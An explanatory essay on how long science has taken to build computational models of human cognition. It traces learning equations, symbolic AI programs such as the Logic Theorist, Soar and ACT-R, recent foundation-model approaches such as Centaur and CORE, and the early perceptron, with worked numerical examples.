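# How long it takes science to build accurate computational models of human cognition

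## What would count as an accurate model of human cognition, and when did the work begin?

A computational model of human cognition is a program or a set of equations that predicts what a person will do, think or remember from what that person sees, hears or reads. Researchers in psychology, computer science and neuroscience have been building these models since the mid-twentieth century. Some models apply explicit rules to symbols, some are networks of simple connected units loosely inspired by neurons, and some use probability theory to describe how people reason from incomplete information. The newest are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that researchers have trained further on records of human choices.

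*Introduction to Computational Models of Cognition*, an online textbook, compares these models to city maps, which would be useless if they reproduced the whole city inch by inch. Models, like maps, can still be more or less accurate. How long an accurate model of cognition takes to build depends on what "accurate" means and on the year in which the counting starts, so two people who agree on every event in the history can still disagree by decades about how long the work has taken.

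### Two slot machines and one player

Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines a hundred times, and the machines pay out at different rates that she doesn't know. We want to predict her next choice. A simple verbal theory might be that people go back to whatever has paid off. This is probably right, but it leaves open how much one win counts, whether a win twenty plays ago still matters, and why someone who is doing well on the left machine would ever try the one on the right.

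Anyone who writes a computational model has to answer these questions with numbers. A common model keeps a running value for each machine. After every play it moves the value of the chosen machine part of the way towards what the machine just paid:

new value = old value + α × (payout − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the player got and what she expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one surprise moves her. A second equation turns the two values into a probability:

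P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of left − value of right)))

Here β sets how strictly she follows the values; at zero she is tossing a coin.

Both machines start with a value of 0.5, with α at 0.3 and β at 5. She plays left and wins 1, so the value of left rises to 0.65 and the model gives a 68% chance that she plays left again. She does, and wins nothing. The value of left falls to 0.455, just under the other machine, and the chance that she stays drops to 44%. Researchers score the model with the negative log-likelihood, a penalty for giving low probability to the choice the person made. If she now switches, which the model gave a 56% chance, the penalty is 0.59. If she stays, it is 0.81. A model that gave each machine a 50% chance would get 0.69 either way. The modeller usually picks the α and β that make the total penalty as small as possible.

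In *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, Guest and Martin separate the verbal description of a theory, its formal specification and the code that runs it, and they argue that people often misjudge their own theories until they write the code. In their example, one 18-inch pizza holds more food than two 12-inch ones (254 square inches against 226). This surprises people who know the formula for the area of a circle, because they believe they are using the formula when they are in fact counting pizzas.

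In 1975 James McClelland, a psychologist who later became a leading builder of neural network models, submitted a paper exploring what would follow if information leaked continuously from one stage of mental processing to the next, instead of moving on only when a stage had finished. As he recalls in McClelland (2009), *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, the reviewers found the idea interesting but could not really understand what he was proposing, and the editor urged him to simulate it. Psychologists at the time assumed that if two changes to a task each slowed people down, and the delays added together, then the mind must be working in separate steps. The simulation showed something new to cognitive psychology, which was that a continuous model without such steps often produced delays that added together too.

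### One task, many tasks, or the machinery

The slot machine model is designed for a single task. It produces no output for others, such as memorising a list of words. This is fine for many purposes, and much good modelling in psychology has kept to this scope.

A more ambitious target is a general model of behaviour, one that predicts what people do across many different tasks. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes the most recent attempt, COntextual Retrieval and Encoding (CORE), a model fitted to about seven million choices from 137 experiments. CORE predicts a participant's next button press from a transcript of the session so far, including the instructions, the feedback and the participant's earlier answers. Its memory stores prediction errors, the same basic idea as in the slot machine equation. The experiments only cover tasks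 in which people press buttons, so they leave out much of what people do with their minds.

The remaining target is a mechanistic model, whose parts correspond to real processes in the mind and, in the most demanding version, to circuits in the brain. David Marr, a British neuroscientist, set out the standard framework for this in *Vision* (1982). He proposed that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

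In the slot machine case, the problem is to win as much as possible from two machines with unknown odds. The value-updating equation is one proposal about the steps people use to solve it. A player might instead recall individual plays and compare them, or just stay after a win and switch after a loss. Many neuroscientists think that cells releasing dopamine signal something close to the prediction error, which is a claim about implementation. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that a model can match people at Marr's computational level and differ from them at the algorithmic level, because it solves the same task by other means. Extending a model to more experiments therefore makes it more general, but may not make it a better account of the mechanism people use.

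### Known data, new people, new tasks

Whatever the target, researchers can hold a model to different standards, some much stricter than others. The least strict is that the model fits data the modeller already has. A model with enough adjustable parts can fit almost anything, including the chance features of a particular sample. Binz and Schulz ran into this problem with CORE, which breaks its transcripts into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. When they replaced the phonemes with the text fragments that language models normally use, the model fitted its training data better but predicted new sessions worse.

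This is why modellers keep some data back while they build. Predicting these held-out data is a fairer test, and usually it means predicting new people on familiar tasks. (Perfection is out of reach even in principle, since people vary in their own responses; researchers call the best achievable score the noise ceiling, and the share of the predictable variation that a model captures its completeness.)

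The hardest standard is to predict behaviour on a new task, or after someone changes the conditions. A model can fit known data well and still fail this test, as the slot machines show. Suppose that everyone in the data played machines whose odds never changed. A model that learns from each payout will fit their choices. A cruder rule, which tries both machines for ten plays and then stays with the one that paid more, may fit them nearly as well. Testing both models on new volunteers who play the same machines may not distinguish them. But if the experimenter swaps the odds halfway through without warning, people will mostly move to the better machine after enough losses, while the crude rule never will, a failure that the original data could not have revealed.

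Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen language models on 10.7 million human choices from 160 experiments and compared eight that were matched closely enough for a clean comparison. The average penalty ranged from 0.509 to 0.537 on new participants in familiar experiments, and from 0.788 to 1.033 on eighteen experiments outside the training data. The penalties may have been higher simply because the new experiments were harder to predict, but the spread between the best and worst models also grew almost ninefold. A researcher who had looked only at new participants would have had little reason to prefer one model over another. On the new experiments, only three of the fourteen models did better than the study's best model with no training on human choices.

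To predict the effects of an intervention, a model also needs a part that corresponds to what the intervention changes. If a drug dulls people's response to surprise, a modeller can lower the learning rate, α, and work out how behaviour should change. A model trained only on a large record of past choices may have no such part.

### Prediction without explanation, and the reverse

A model might pass all these tests and still leave people unsatisfied. The sharpest dispute so far concerns Centaur, a language model that Binz and other researchers trained on human choices and presented as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) reply that it leads away from one because it proposes no mechanism. They argue that a theory of memory has to rule things out. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or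 longer lists to be recalled better than shorter ones, but a model like Centaur could learn either pattern if trained on data that showed it. One of the critics, Christian Lebiere, helped develop ACT-R, a rival approach that builds models from explicit memory and rule mechanisms, so the group has a stake in the answer. Their argument still holds, because if a model could have fitted the opposite result just as easily, its fit is little evidence of why people behave as they do.

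Oh and Gobet, who build models of the Centaur type themselves, concede that their models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They propose using the models to measure how predictable people are on a given task, and say that if a model of this kind predicts choices much better than an explanatory theory does, the theory has left something out. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) warns of replacing one black box, the brain, with another of comparable complexity.

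Binz and Schulz take a middle position. They built CORE from principles that psychologists already accept, and they call good fit "necessary but not sufficient". A model that predicts a person's next choice is normally given their real earlier choices, and because people often repeat themselves, it can score well by relying on those choices. So they also had CORE complete the experiments on its own and checked whether its behaviour showed the effects that the original studies had reported. It reproduced 50 of 67, including all eleven on exploration but only seven of twelve in language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. This is a better test than fit, but the experiments came from the same collection as the training data, so it does not show that CORE can handle a new task.

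The opposite failing is older and probably more common. Hofman, Sharma and Watts observe in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that social scientists have historically looked for causal explanations and often ignored how well those explanations predict anything. An appealing mechanism is easy to propose if nobody tests it on new cases. As McClelland's simulation showed, two quite different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of delays, and then more data of the same sort can't decide between them. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing several candidate models, or versions of one model with parts removed, on experiments whose results would distinguish the rival theories. These comparisons are slow, and a single overall score does not capture what they test.

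### Research programmes and mature sciences

McClelland notes that a bad fit doesn't prove a model's central idea wrong either, because the fault may lie in a simplification. By 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos had built an account of science around this problem. He proposed judging a research programme, meaning a series of theories that share core assumptions and that a community revises over decades. The community protects the core and adjusts the assumptions around it. In the slot machine case, the core might be that people learn from prediction errors. If the model doesn't fit the data, a modeller can keep that core and give wins and losses separate learning rates, or let old values fade.

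Lakatos considered these adjustments legitimate if they also predicted new facts and some of those predictions came true. He called a programme that met this standard progressive, and one that was only patched after each surprise degenerating. The distinction is useful but hard to apply at any given time, because a programme that looks stuck can recover.

"Mature science" is a looser term. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, used it for fields whose members share a framework and can solve puzzles within it without repeatedly reopening its foundations. Lakatos wanted more: programmes in which researchers can use the core ideas to decide in advance where to look next. In practice, people seem to mean some mixture of agreed measurements, results that build on each other and predictions that hold in new conditions. Psychology has plenty of agreed measurements, but Binz and Schulz complain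 that its principles were developed in isolation from one another, so nobody knew how much they explained together. A field in that position is not yet mature by Kuhn's or Lakatos's standard.

### When the clock starts

*Introduction to Computational Models of Cognition* says that no single event or paper marks the founding of the field, so it gives no date. At least three dates are defensible.

| Starting point | Year | Years to 2026 | Reason to start here |
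|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Wundt's psychology laboratory in Leipzig, usually counted as the first | 1879 | 147 | Psychologists began the organised collection of the measurements that a model has to predict. |
| Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation*, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's paper on an idealised neuron | 1943 | 83 | Both works treated thinking as a process that a physical device could carry out. |
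| The Logic Theorist, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's theorem-proving program | 1956 | 70 | Researchers had a running program that solved problems by shortcuts like those people use. |

Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, gave an early and unusually clear account of what a model is. He defined it as a physical system whose parts stand in the same relations as the parts of the thing it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that looks nothing like the sea but works as the tides do in the respects that matter. Craik suggested that thought works the same way, with the brain translating outside events into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into an action or an expectation. He had no program to run, so 1943 is the date of the idea rather than of a working model.

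Estimates of the time remaining depend heavily on the start date. Someone who believes that the job is half done and that progress is steady would expect another 70 years if they count from the Logic Theorist and another 147 if they count from Leipzig. The start could also be placed earlier or later. Ernst Heinrich Weber was fitting mathematics to people's perception of small differences earlier in the nineteenth century. Binz and Schulz write that the ingredients for a general model of behaviour (large data sets, suitable models and enough computing power) are only "now finally in place", which would put the real start of that project in the 2020s.

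Calendar years also overstate the effort. Guest and Martin observe that most psychology papers contain no computational model, and that most psychologists have no training in modelling beyond the statistics they use to analyse their data. For much of either period, 147 years or 70, only a small part of the field was working on the problem.

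## What did symbolic AI promise about the mind, and what did it deliver?

Symbolic AI models thinking as rules that operate on explicit symbols, such as the letters in a logical formula or the pieces on a chessboard. Its founders Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) that a theory of problem solving should predict how a person performs on a given task, identify the processes the person uses, and explain how people learn them, and they promised psychologists such a theory. They also argued for a new standard of explanation, under which a program explains a behaviour if it produces that behaviour from simple, fully specified operations.

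Their example was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, a task about as hard as high-school geometry. Given a theorem, it looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the new one by replacing one expression with another. If it found none, it looked for a simpler statement that implied the theorem and tried to prove that instead. Researchers call such shortcuts heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but sometimes fail. Newell had learned about heuristics as a student. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, report that he took every class the mathematician George Polya taught, beginning with one based on Polya's book about heuristic reasoning, *How to Solve It*.

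Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program, in order, the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of them (73%). About half the proofs took less than a minute each, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The researchers estimated that an exhaustive search would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes.

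It was less clear that the Logic Theorist worked as people do. Newell, Shaw and Simon pointed to several resemblances, including that the program divided problems into subproblems and that its trial and error could lead to a sudden solution, like human insight. Its success also depended on the order in which it met the problems. With all the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. With its memory wiped it failed, and with one earlier theorem restored as a hint it succeeded in fifteen minutes. People also find a problem easier after solving the right related problems, but the same would be true of almost any program that reuses its earlier results and gives up after a while, however little it had in common with a human mind. Newell, Shaw and Simon had not fitted the program to human data, and they acknowledged that psychologists had only qualitative descriptions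 to compare it with. In *Human Problem Solving*, a summary of the theory as it stood in 1970, Simon and Newell called the evidence "slender".

### One method for many problems

The same team designed its next program, the General Problem Solver of 1957, to keep the method separate from the subject matter. One procedure, called means-ends analysis, would work on logic, puzzles or anything else that a programmer could describe in the right form. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how it works. Three discs sit on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom and the smallest at the top. The player has to move them all to the rightmost peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

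1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick out the most important difference. The largest disc is on the left and should be on the right.
2. Find an operation that would remove this difference: move the largest disc to the right-hand peg.
3. Check whether the rules allow it. They don't, because two discs lie on top, so clearing those two onto the middle peg becomes a new goal.
4. Apply the same procedure to the new goal. The medium disc has to go to the middle peg, but the small disc lies on it, so the small disc must first go to the right-hand peg.

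That last move is legal, so the program makes it and then works back up through its unfinished goals. It moves the medium disc to the middle, the small disc on top of it, and the largest disc to the right. Three more moves bring the other two discs across.

People sometimes reason this way. Simon and Newell found it prominent in their records of people proving theorems, and for a decade they put it at the centre of their theory. By 1970 they had concluded from data on more tasks that it was only a special case of selective search guided by whatever information the problem contains.

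In chess, a more efficient search method turned out to be less human. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that players follow one line of moves until they reach a position they can judge, then return to the position on the board and try another line. MATER, a program that Simon wrote with George Baylor to find checkmates, kept a list of promising positions and continued from whichever looked best. This was more efficient, but people don't do it. Simon and Newell argued that this is because nobody can hold such a list in short-term memory. A programmer could therefore improve a chess program in ways that made it a less accurate model of a human player, and from this point the aims of AI and psychology began to separate.

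### Comparing a program with a person thinking aloud

To test a program as a model of a person, Newell and Simon needed more than a score or a solution time, so they recorded people talking as they worked. Ohlsson, who trained in the method at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the analysis in *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012). Newell and Simon first listed the concepts and moves a person mentioned. From these they derived the person's "problem space", meaning all the situations the person might consider and the steps that lead from one to another. They translated each remark into a step through that space, then looked for a rule behind each kind of step by checking what was true whenever the person took it. Finally, they wrote the rules as a program, ran it and compared its steps with the person's.

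One of their puzzles was a sum in which every letter stands for a different digit, with the hint that D is 5:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine remaining digits to the nine remaining letters. Someone who tried five a minute would need about 50 days to get through them all, yet many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less by working on whichever column they know most about.

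In the right-hand column 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries over. In the column second from the left, O plus E gives O again, which can only happen if E is 0, or if E is 9 and a 1 is carried in. T is already 0, so E is 9. R must be odd, because it is the last digit of L + L + 1, and more than 5, because the left-hand column adds G to 5. E is already 9, so R is 7. A + A plus a carried 1 must make 9, so A is 4, and L must be 8 to produce that carry. In the left-hand column, 5 + G plus a carried 1 makes 7, so G is 1. Trying the remaining digits gives N = 6, B = 3 and O = 2, and the sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

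A program that always picks the most constrained column fills in the letters in this order. Simon and Newell report that people follow "roughly this same order", which suggests that people also work one step at a time and avoid having to remember much.

Simon and Newell claimed that selective search under tight memory limits accounted for "most" of the behaviour they had observed in chess, logic and letter puzzles. Ohlsson explains that researchers could also measure the match numerically, by counting the share of a person's steps that the rules covered or by comparing the number of rules with the number of situations. A good result on either measure is evidence of fit, the least strict of the standards set out earlier, because the researchers took the rules from the transcript they wanted to explain. Each new person required a new transcript and often a new program. Ohlsson thinks the lack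 of a systematic way to combine results across people is one reason the method never became a standard tool. Newell was trying to speed up the method as early as 1971. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) describes a program meant to work out a person's changing state of knowledge from what the person said aloud.

Critics also complained that the theory only describes what people do after they have found a way to look at a problem. Suppose a tennis club has 109 entries for a knockout tournament and wants to know how many matches it must hold. Someone who starts drawing possible brackets faces an enormous search, but someone who notices that each match eliminates one player sees at once that the answer is 108. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the right way to look at the problem. Simon and Newell, who gave this example, admitted that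 their answers on this point were "fragmentary and conjectural". More than forty years later, Ohlsson still called the theory seriously incomplete for the same reason, although he also thinks it remains the best account of how people tackle unfamiliar problems.

### Four predictions for 1967

In 1957 Simon gave a talk, written with Newell, to a meeting of operations researchers and made four predictions for the next ten years. The journal *Operations Research* published the talk in 1958.

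| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing. | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s, in 1996. Whether it was important is arguable. |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value. | There is no agreed date. |
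| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". | False for programs. Partly true for qualitative statements, in one branch of psychology. |

People often quote the fourth prediction without its second half, which makes it look worse than it was. The first half, that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs, was wrong in 1967 and is still wrong, since most psychology papers contain no computational model. The second half, which also counted qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs, did better. By 1970 Simon and Newell could say that the study of people as information processors had joined the mainstream of experimental psychology. Researchers were arguing about whether people search their memories serially or in parallel, and whether a search stops once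 it finds its target. Claims like these describe the characteristics of a program, even when nobody has written the program. Still, "most theories in psychology" includes theories of personality, mental illness and social life, where little of this applied. The second half is also so loosely worded that it would be hard to prove false.

Simon never gave up the predictions. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him where the chess prediction had appeared. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons. This is defensible if a forecast only has to get the direction right. But the chess prediction was poor on timing. It took forty years to come true, four times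 as long as Simon had allowed, even though chess had the clearest rules of the four and success was easiest to check.

### Fifty-nine phenomena and twenty-four oppositions

Newell soon worried about the kind of psychology that the looser half of the fourth prediction describes. At a symposium of experimental psychologists, he said he was half delighted and half distressed. He thought the experiments presented there were excellent, but could not see how they would ever fit together. His comments became *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972; now usually dated 1973).

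In a few minutes, Allen Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and were investigating, from chess players' memory for positions to the moon illusion. He also listed 24 "binary oppositions", the either-or questions that psychologists used to organise their experiments, such as nature or nurture, one memory system or two, and serial or parallel processing. He thought psychologists behaved as if they were playing twenty questions, trying to settle one yes-or-no question about the mind and then moving to the next, but the questions never got settled.

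Newell took an example from an issue of *Science* that arrived as he was writing. When people hear three items in the left ear while hearing three different ones in the right, they find it easier to report one ear and then the other than to report the items pair by pair. Donald Broadbent, the British psychologist who did the original experiments, had explained this by the time it takes to switch between ears. Eighteen years and hundreds of papers later, the new article proposed that the items simply fade from memory at a steady rate, and that some have to be remembered longer when people report in pairs. Newell did not say whether this was right, but he was confident that it would not end the argument. He concluded that psychological issues "have difficulty even fading away".

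Newell blamed this mainly on theories that described parts of a process but left out the control structure, the part of a program that determines which operation comes next. A theory of memory might specify several stores and how fast each one loses its contents, but not how a person uses them in a particular task. Since people can do the same task by quite different methods, a defender of the theory can always explain an awkward result by supposing that people used a different method. Newell also objected to how loosely researchers connected their findings. They could use a single experiment to challenge a large body of work without having to show that their own explanation fitted the rest of that work.

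Newell doubted that psychologists would have a mature science if they carried on in the same way for thirty more years and produced another hundred phenomena and another forty oppositions.

The thirty years ended around 2003, and the record mostly supports Newell's forecast. Psychologists found many more phenomena. They still debate several of the oppositions on his list, and they added new ones, such as whether children form the past tense by rule or by association. In 2026 Binz and Schulz made a complaint close to Newell's, that psychologists had developed their principles in isolation. The forecast is hard to grade strictly, though, because he gave no measure of "adding up", and because those who repeat the complaint are usually offering a general theory of their own. He was also predicting what would happen if nobody changed course, and some people did, starting with Newell himself.

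### Newell's three remedies

One remedy was to build complete models that carry out the experimental task, including the control structure. The only suitable scheme Newell knew of was the production system, a collection of if-then rules that act on the contents of a short-term memory. For example, a rule might be "if the goal is to add two digits and both digits are in memory, then recall their sum." A rule can fire when its "if" part matches what is in memory. Firing changes what is in memory, which allows another rule to fire.

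He also suggested that researchers choose one complicated task, such as chess or perhaps mental multiplication, and explain all of it. Newell admired Donald Dansereau's thesis on mental multiplication. Dansereau needed half a dozen or more timings for his model, such as how long it takes to move a digit in or out of memory. He measured each one in a small separate experiment instead of adjusting them all until the model fitted.

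The last proposal was a single program that would perform many small experimental tasks. It would have to take in the instructions for each task as well as carry them out. Newell mentioned a standard intelligence test as a possible target.

Complete models with explicit control became normal, but only among the minority of psychologists who build models. The plan to explain one complicated task thoroughly was less successful. Ohlsson dates the decline of research on complex problem solving to the early 1990s and attributes it partly to the search for general principles, which drew researchers towards other questions. The idea of a single program for many tasks had the largest effect. It led to cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of mechanisms meant to underlie behaviour in every task.

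Newell had ended his paper by imagining that all might be well by 1992, the year he expected to retire. He spent the 1980s working on an architecture called Soar and died in July 1992. His last book, *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), argued that psychologists had enough results to begin building single theories of the whole mind, and it offered Soar as a candidate. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), a memorial essay and so a friendly source, says the book records vast progress towards generality over thirty years.

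Soar treats every task as a search through a problem space. When its rules don't determine what to do next, for example because two moves look equally good, it sets a goal of resolving the impasse, perhaps by simulating each move in turn. It then stores the result as a new rule so that it can avoid the same impasse later. Researchers later used Soar to simulate pilots in a military exercise with 5,000 participants, some of them human pilots. The simulation was impressive engineering, but flying a mission competently is weak evidence that a program flies it as a person would. Specialists in memory, language and perception tended to find the theory crude in their own fields, and in 1992 one commentator, Vere, compared its reception to an "attack of the killer bees".

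### ACT-R and the arithmetic of forgetting

ACT-R has been tested more closely against human data than Soar has. The psychologist John Anderson published the first version of the theory in 1976 and has revised it with a growing community since. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, accepted Newell and Simon's framework but argued that it needed a notion of strength. Without one, it could not explain why the same person solves the same problem differently on different days, or why people get faster with practice.

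An ACT-R model has two kinds of knowledge. Facts, called chunks, are stored in long-term memory, and production rules determine what to do with them. Separate modules handle vision, hearing, hand movements and speech. The modules can work at the same time, but only one rule can fire at a time, and each firing takes about a twentieth of a second. A modeller who describes a sequence of mental steps therefore also predicts how long it will take.

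Whether a person can recall a fact depends on its activation, a number that rises with use and falls with time. The main part of it is the base activation:

base activation = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + …)

Each t is the time in seconds since one of the times the person met or used the fact, and d is the rate of decay, which modellers usually set at 0.5. Suppose someone met a fact 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. The recent meeting contributes 10^−0.5, or 0.316, and the older one contributes 100^−0.5, or 0.100. The base activation is the natural logarithm of their sum, 0.416, which is about −0.88. If another 100 seconds pass without practice, the two contributions shrink to 0.095 and 0.071, and the base activation falls to about −1.80.

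The justification for this formula is that forgetting is useful. Facts that someone has needed often and recently are the likeliest to be needed again, and base activation is meant to track the odds of that. ACT-R then adds a boost from whatever the person is attending to, makes a deduction if the fact only partly matches what the person is looking for, and adds some random noise. The total yields two predictions:

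time to recall = F × e^(−activation)

chance of recall = 1 / (1 + e^((threshold − activation) / s))

The chance of recall follows the same S-shaped curve as the choice rule for the slot machines. F sets the time scale, the threshold is the activation at which recall succeeds half the time, and s is the amount of noise. If we ignore the effects of context and set F to half a second, the threshold to −1.5 and s to 0.4, a person has an 83% chance of recalling a fact with an activation of −0.88 and takes about 1.2 seconds. After the further 100 seconds, the chance is 32% and a successful recall takes about 3 seconds. Activation determines both errors and delays, so a modeller who adjusts it to fit the errors also changes the predicted delays.

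Researchers have used these equations to fit data on how people memorise lists and learn arithmetic. In the Tower of Hanoi, the General Problem Solver never loses track of an unfinished goal, but an ACT-R model does. It makes mistakes at the same points where people do, when it has to recall several goals. Like people, it also can't press a button in response to a light in under a tenth of a second, or remember a long list of digits read out one per second.

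Niels Taatgen's model of the English past tense shows ACT-R at its most ambitious. Children often say "went" correctly, later start saying "goed", and eventually return to "went". At first, Taatgen's model can either recall a verb's past tense or recall another verb and copy its pattern. Repeated copying produces a general rule, "add -ed", which the model starts to apply even to irregular verbs, producing errors such as "goed". As the model encounters "went" repeatedly, the activation of that form grows until the model recalls it instead of applying the rule. The model learns this without being corrected, and it explains why irregular verbs tend to be common, since rare irregular forms would be forgotten. But part of the explanation depends on irregular forms being easier to say, and because ACT-R had no theory of speech, the modeller had to add that assumption by hand.

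A cognitive architecture such as ACT-R is fixed, but a modeller still writes the starting rules for each task and often adjusts a few numbers. The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that models are so easy to fit to data that a good fit tells us very little. ACT-R's developers replied that their models share assumptions about timing across many experiments, and that their undergraduates could predict response times, in seconds, without fitting any numbers. Shared timing assumptions do make it harder to fit arbitrary data, but the report about the students comes from their own teachers.

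### The Newell Test

In 2003, thirty years after the date usually given for Newell's complaint, two of ACT-R's developers proposed a broader way to judge theories of the mind. Newell had published two lists of what such a theory must account for, and they reduced these to twelve criteria, which they called the Newell Test. They then used the test to grade ACT-R and classical connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units with learned connections.

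| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour: can learn almost any task | Mixed | Better |
| Works at human speed | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour: serves the person's needs | Better | Better |
| Uses a vast store of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Copes with errors and the unexpected | Mixed | Better |
| Combines different kinds of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Uses natural language | Better | Worse |
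| Shows self-awareness | Worse | Worse |
| Learns from its environment | Better | Better |
| Develops as a child does | Better | Worse |
| Could have evolved | Worst | Worst |
| Could run in a brain | Best | Worse |

The table grades each theory only against itself, which makes it easy to misread. Every theory gets one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst", so ACT-R's "best" for speed means only that speed is its strongest point. ACT-R's developers had planned to give it ordinary letter grades. After reviewers persuaded them to include a second theory, they decided that it made no sense to grade their own theory competitively against somebody else's.

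That removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but some remained because they still chose the measures and judged the evidence for both sides. They had consulted two leading connectionists, James McClelland and David Plaut, who said they took no position on anything in the paper. The ranking also can't measure progress. A perfect theory would get the same set of grades as a terrible one, so repeating the exercise in ten years wouldn't show how far a theory had advanced.

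Some commentators objected to the test itself. The philosopher Joseph Agassi thought it was premature, because nobody knew enough about language or learning to say whether a theory had captured them. Although Taatgen builds ACT-R models himself, he thought the test gave too much credit for covering a topic and too little for ruling out false predictions. His objection seems to me the most damaging, since a theory that could accommodate any result might do well on most of the list.

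 The makers of Centaur have since claimed a score for their own model on the same test.

### Where the architectures stand now

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who between them had worked on Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture called Sigma, described what the three architectures had in common. They called this a standard model of the mind, now known as the Common Model of Cognition. It has a central working memory connected to a long-term memory for facts, another for skills, and modules for perception and movement. The system selects one action about every twentieth of a second. This agreement among people who had spent decades on rival systems was a kind of accumulation that Newell had hoped for.

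The Common Model has had at least one outside check, which matters because agreement among the builders of similar systems is not strong evidence that they are right. In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues used brain scans of 200 people doing seven tasks to compare it with six other proposals about how the main regions of the brain communicate. The Common Model fitted best across the tasks. This supports its overall layout but gives little evidence about whether it can predict what a particular person will do next. The Common Model is a specification with no program to run, so a researcher who wants such predictions has to write a model in a particular architecture.

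ACT-R and Soar are still in use in 2026. Much of the recent work is on combining them with language models, which have the broad knowledge and command of English that the two architectures lack. Laird's group, for example, has used language models to give a Soar agent knowledge about new tasks.

The architectures have met Newell's demand for one set of mechanisms across many tasks, but not his demand that the program take in the instructions itself. A modeller usually turns them into rules for the program. Testing ACT-R on the 137 experiments used for CORE would require writing close to 137 sets of rules, which is one reason the very large data sets of the 2020s have so far been more useful to models that learn directly from the data.

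## How long did neural networks take to match human data?

A neural network learns by changing the strengths of the connections between its units until its outputs come close to the examples in its training data. Unlike ACT-R and Soar, it doesn't need hand-written rules.

Neural networks are older than the Logic Theorist. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an idealised neuron that adds up the signals arriving from other neurons, switches on if the total reaches a threshold, and is otherwise off. A neuron with two inputs computes the logical operation AND if its threshold is 2, because both inputs must be on, and OR if its threshold is 1, because one is enough. Networks of these neurons can compute any statement in basic logic, but McCulloch and Pitts had to choose every connection and threshold by hand, and nothing in the network changed with experience.

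### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, published a way for such units to learn in 1958. His perceptron gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and switches on if the total reaches the threshold. After each example it corrects the weights:

new weight = old weight + rate × (correct output − actual output) × input

The threshold moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Like the slot machine rule, this one learns from errors.

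Suppose a perceptron has two light sensors and should switch on for a card marked on the left but not for a card marked on the right. The left weight starts at 0.2, the right weight at 0.4 and the threshold at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. When we show it the left card, the total is 0.2, so the perceptron stays off when it should be on. The left weight rises to 0.4 and the threshold falls to 0.3, while the right weight stays at 0.4 because its sensor was dark. The perceptron now gets the left card right but wrongly switches on for the right card too, which takes two more corrections to fix.

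If any set of weights can separate the two kinds of example, the rule is guaranteed to find one in a finite number of steps.

The public claims went much further. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which was funding the work, expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. The report was based on a demonstration in which a computer took about fifty trials to learn to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy*, an unsigned web history, quotes Rosenblatt as suggesting that perceptrons might be "fired to the planets as mechanical space explorers".

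### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that a perceptron can't learn some simple tasks, however long it trains. The best-known case is exclusive-or, where the perceptron should switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

- With neither input on, the total is 0 and the unit should be off, so the threshold must be above 0.
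- With only one input on, the unit should be on, so each weight must be at least as large as the threshold.
- With both inputs on, the total is therefore at least twice the threshold, and the unit switches on when it should be off.

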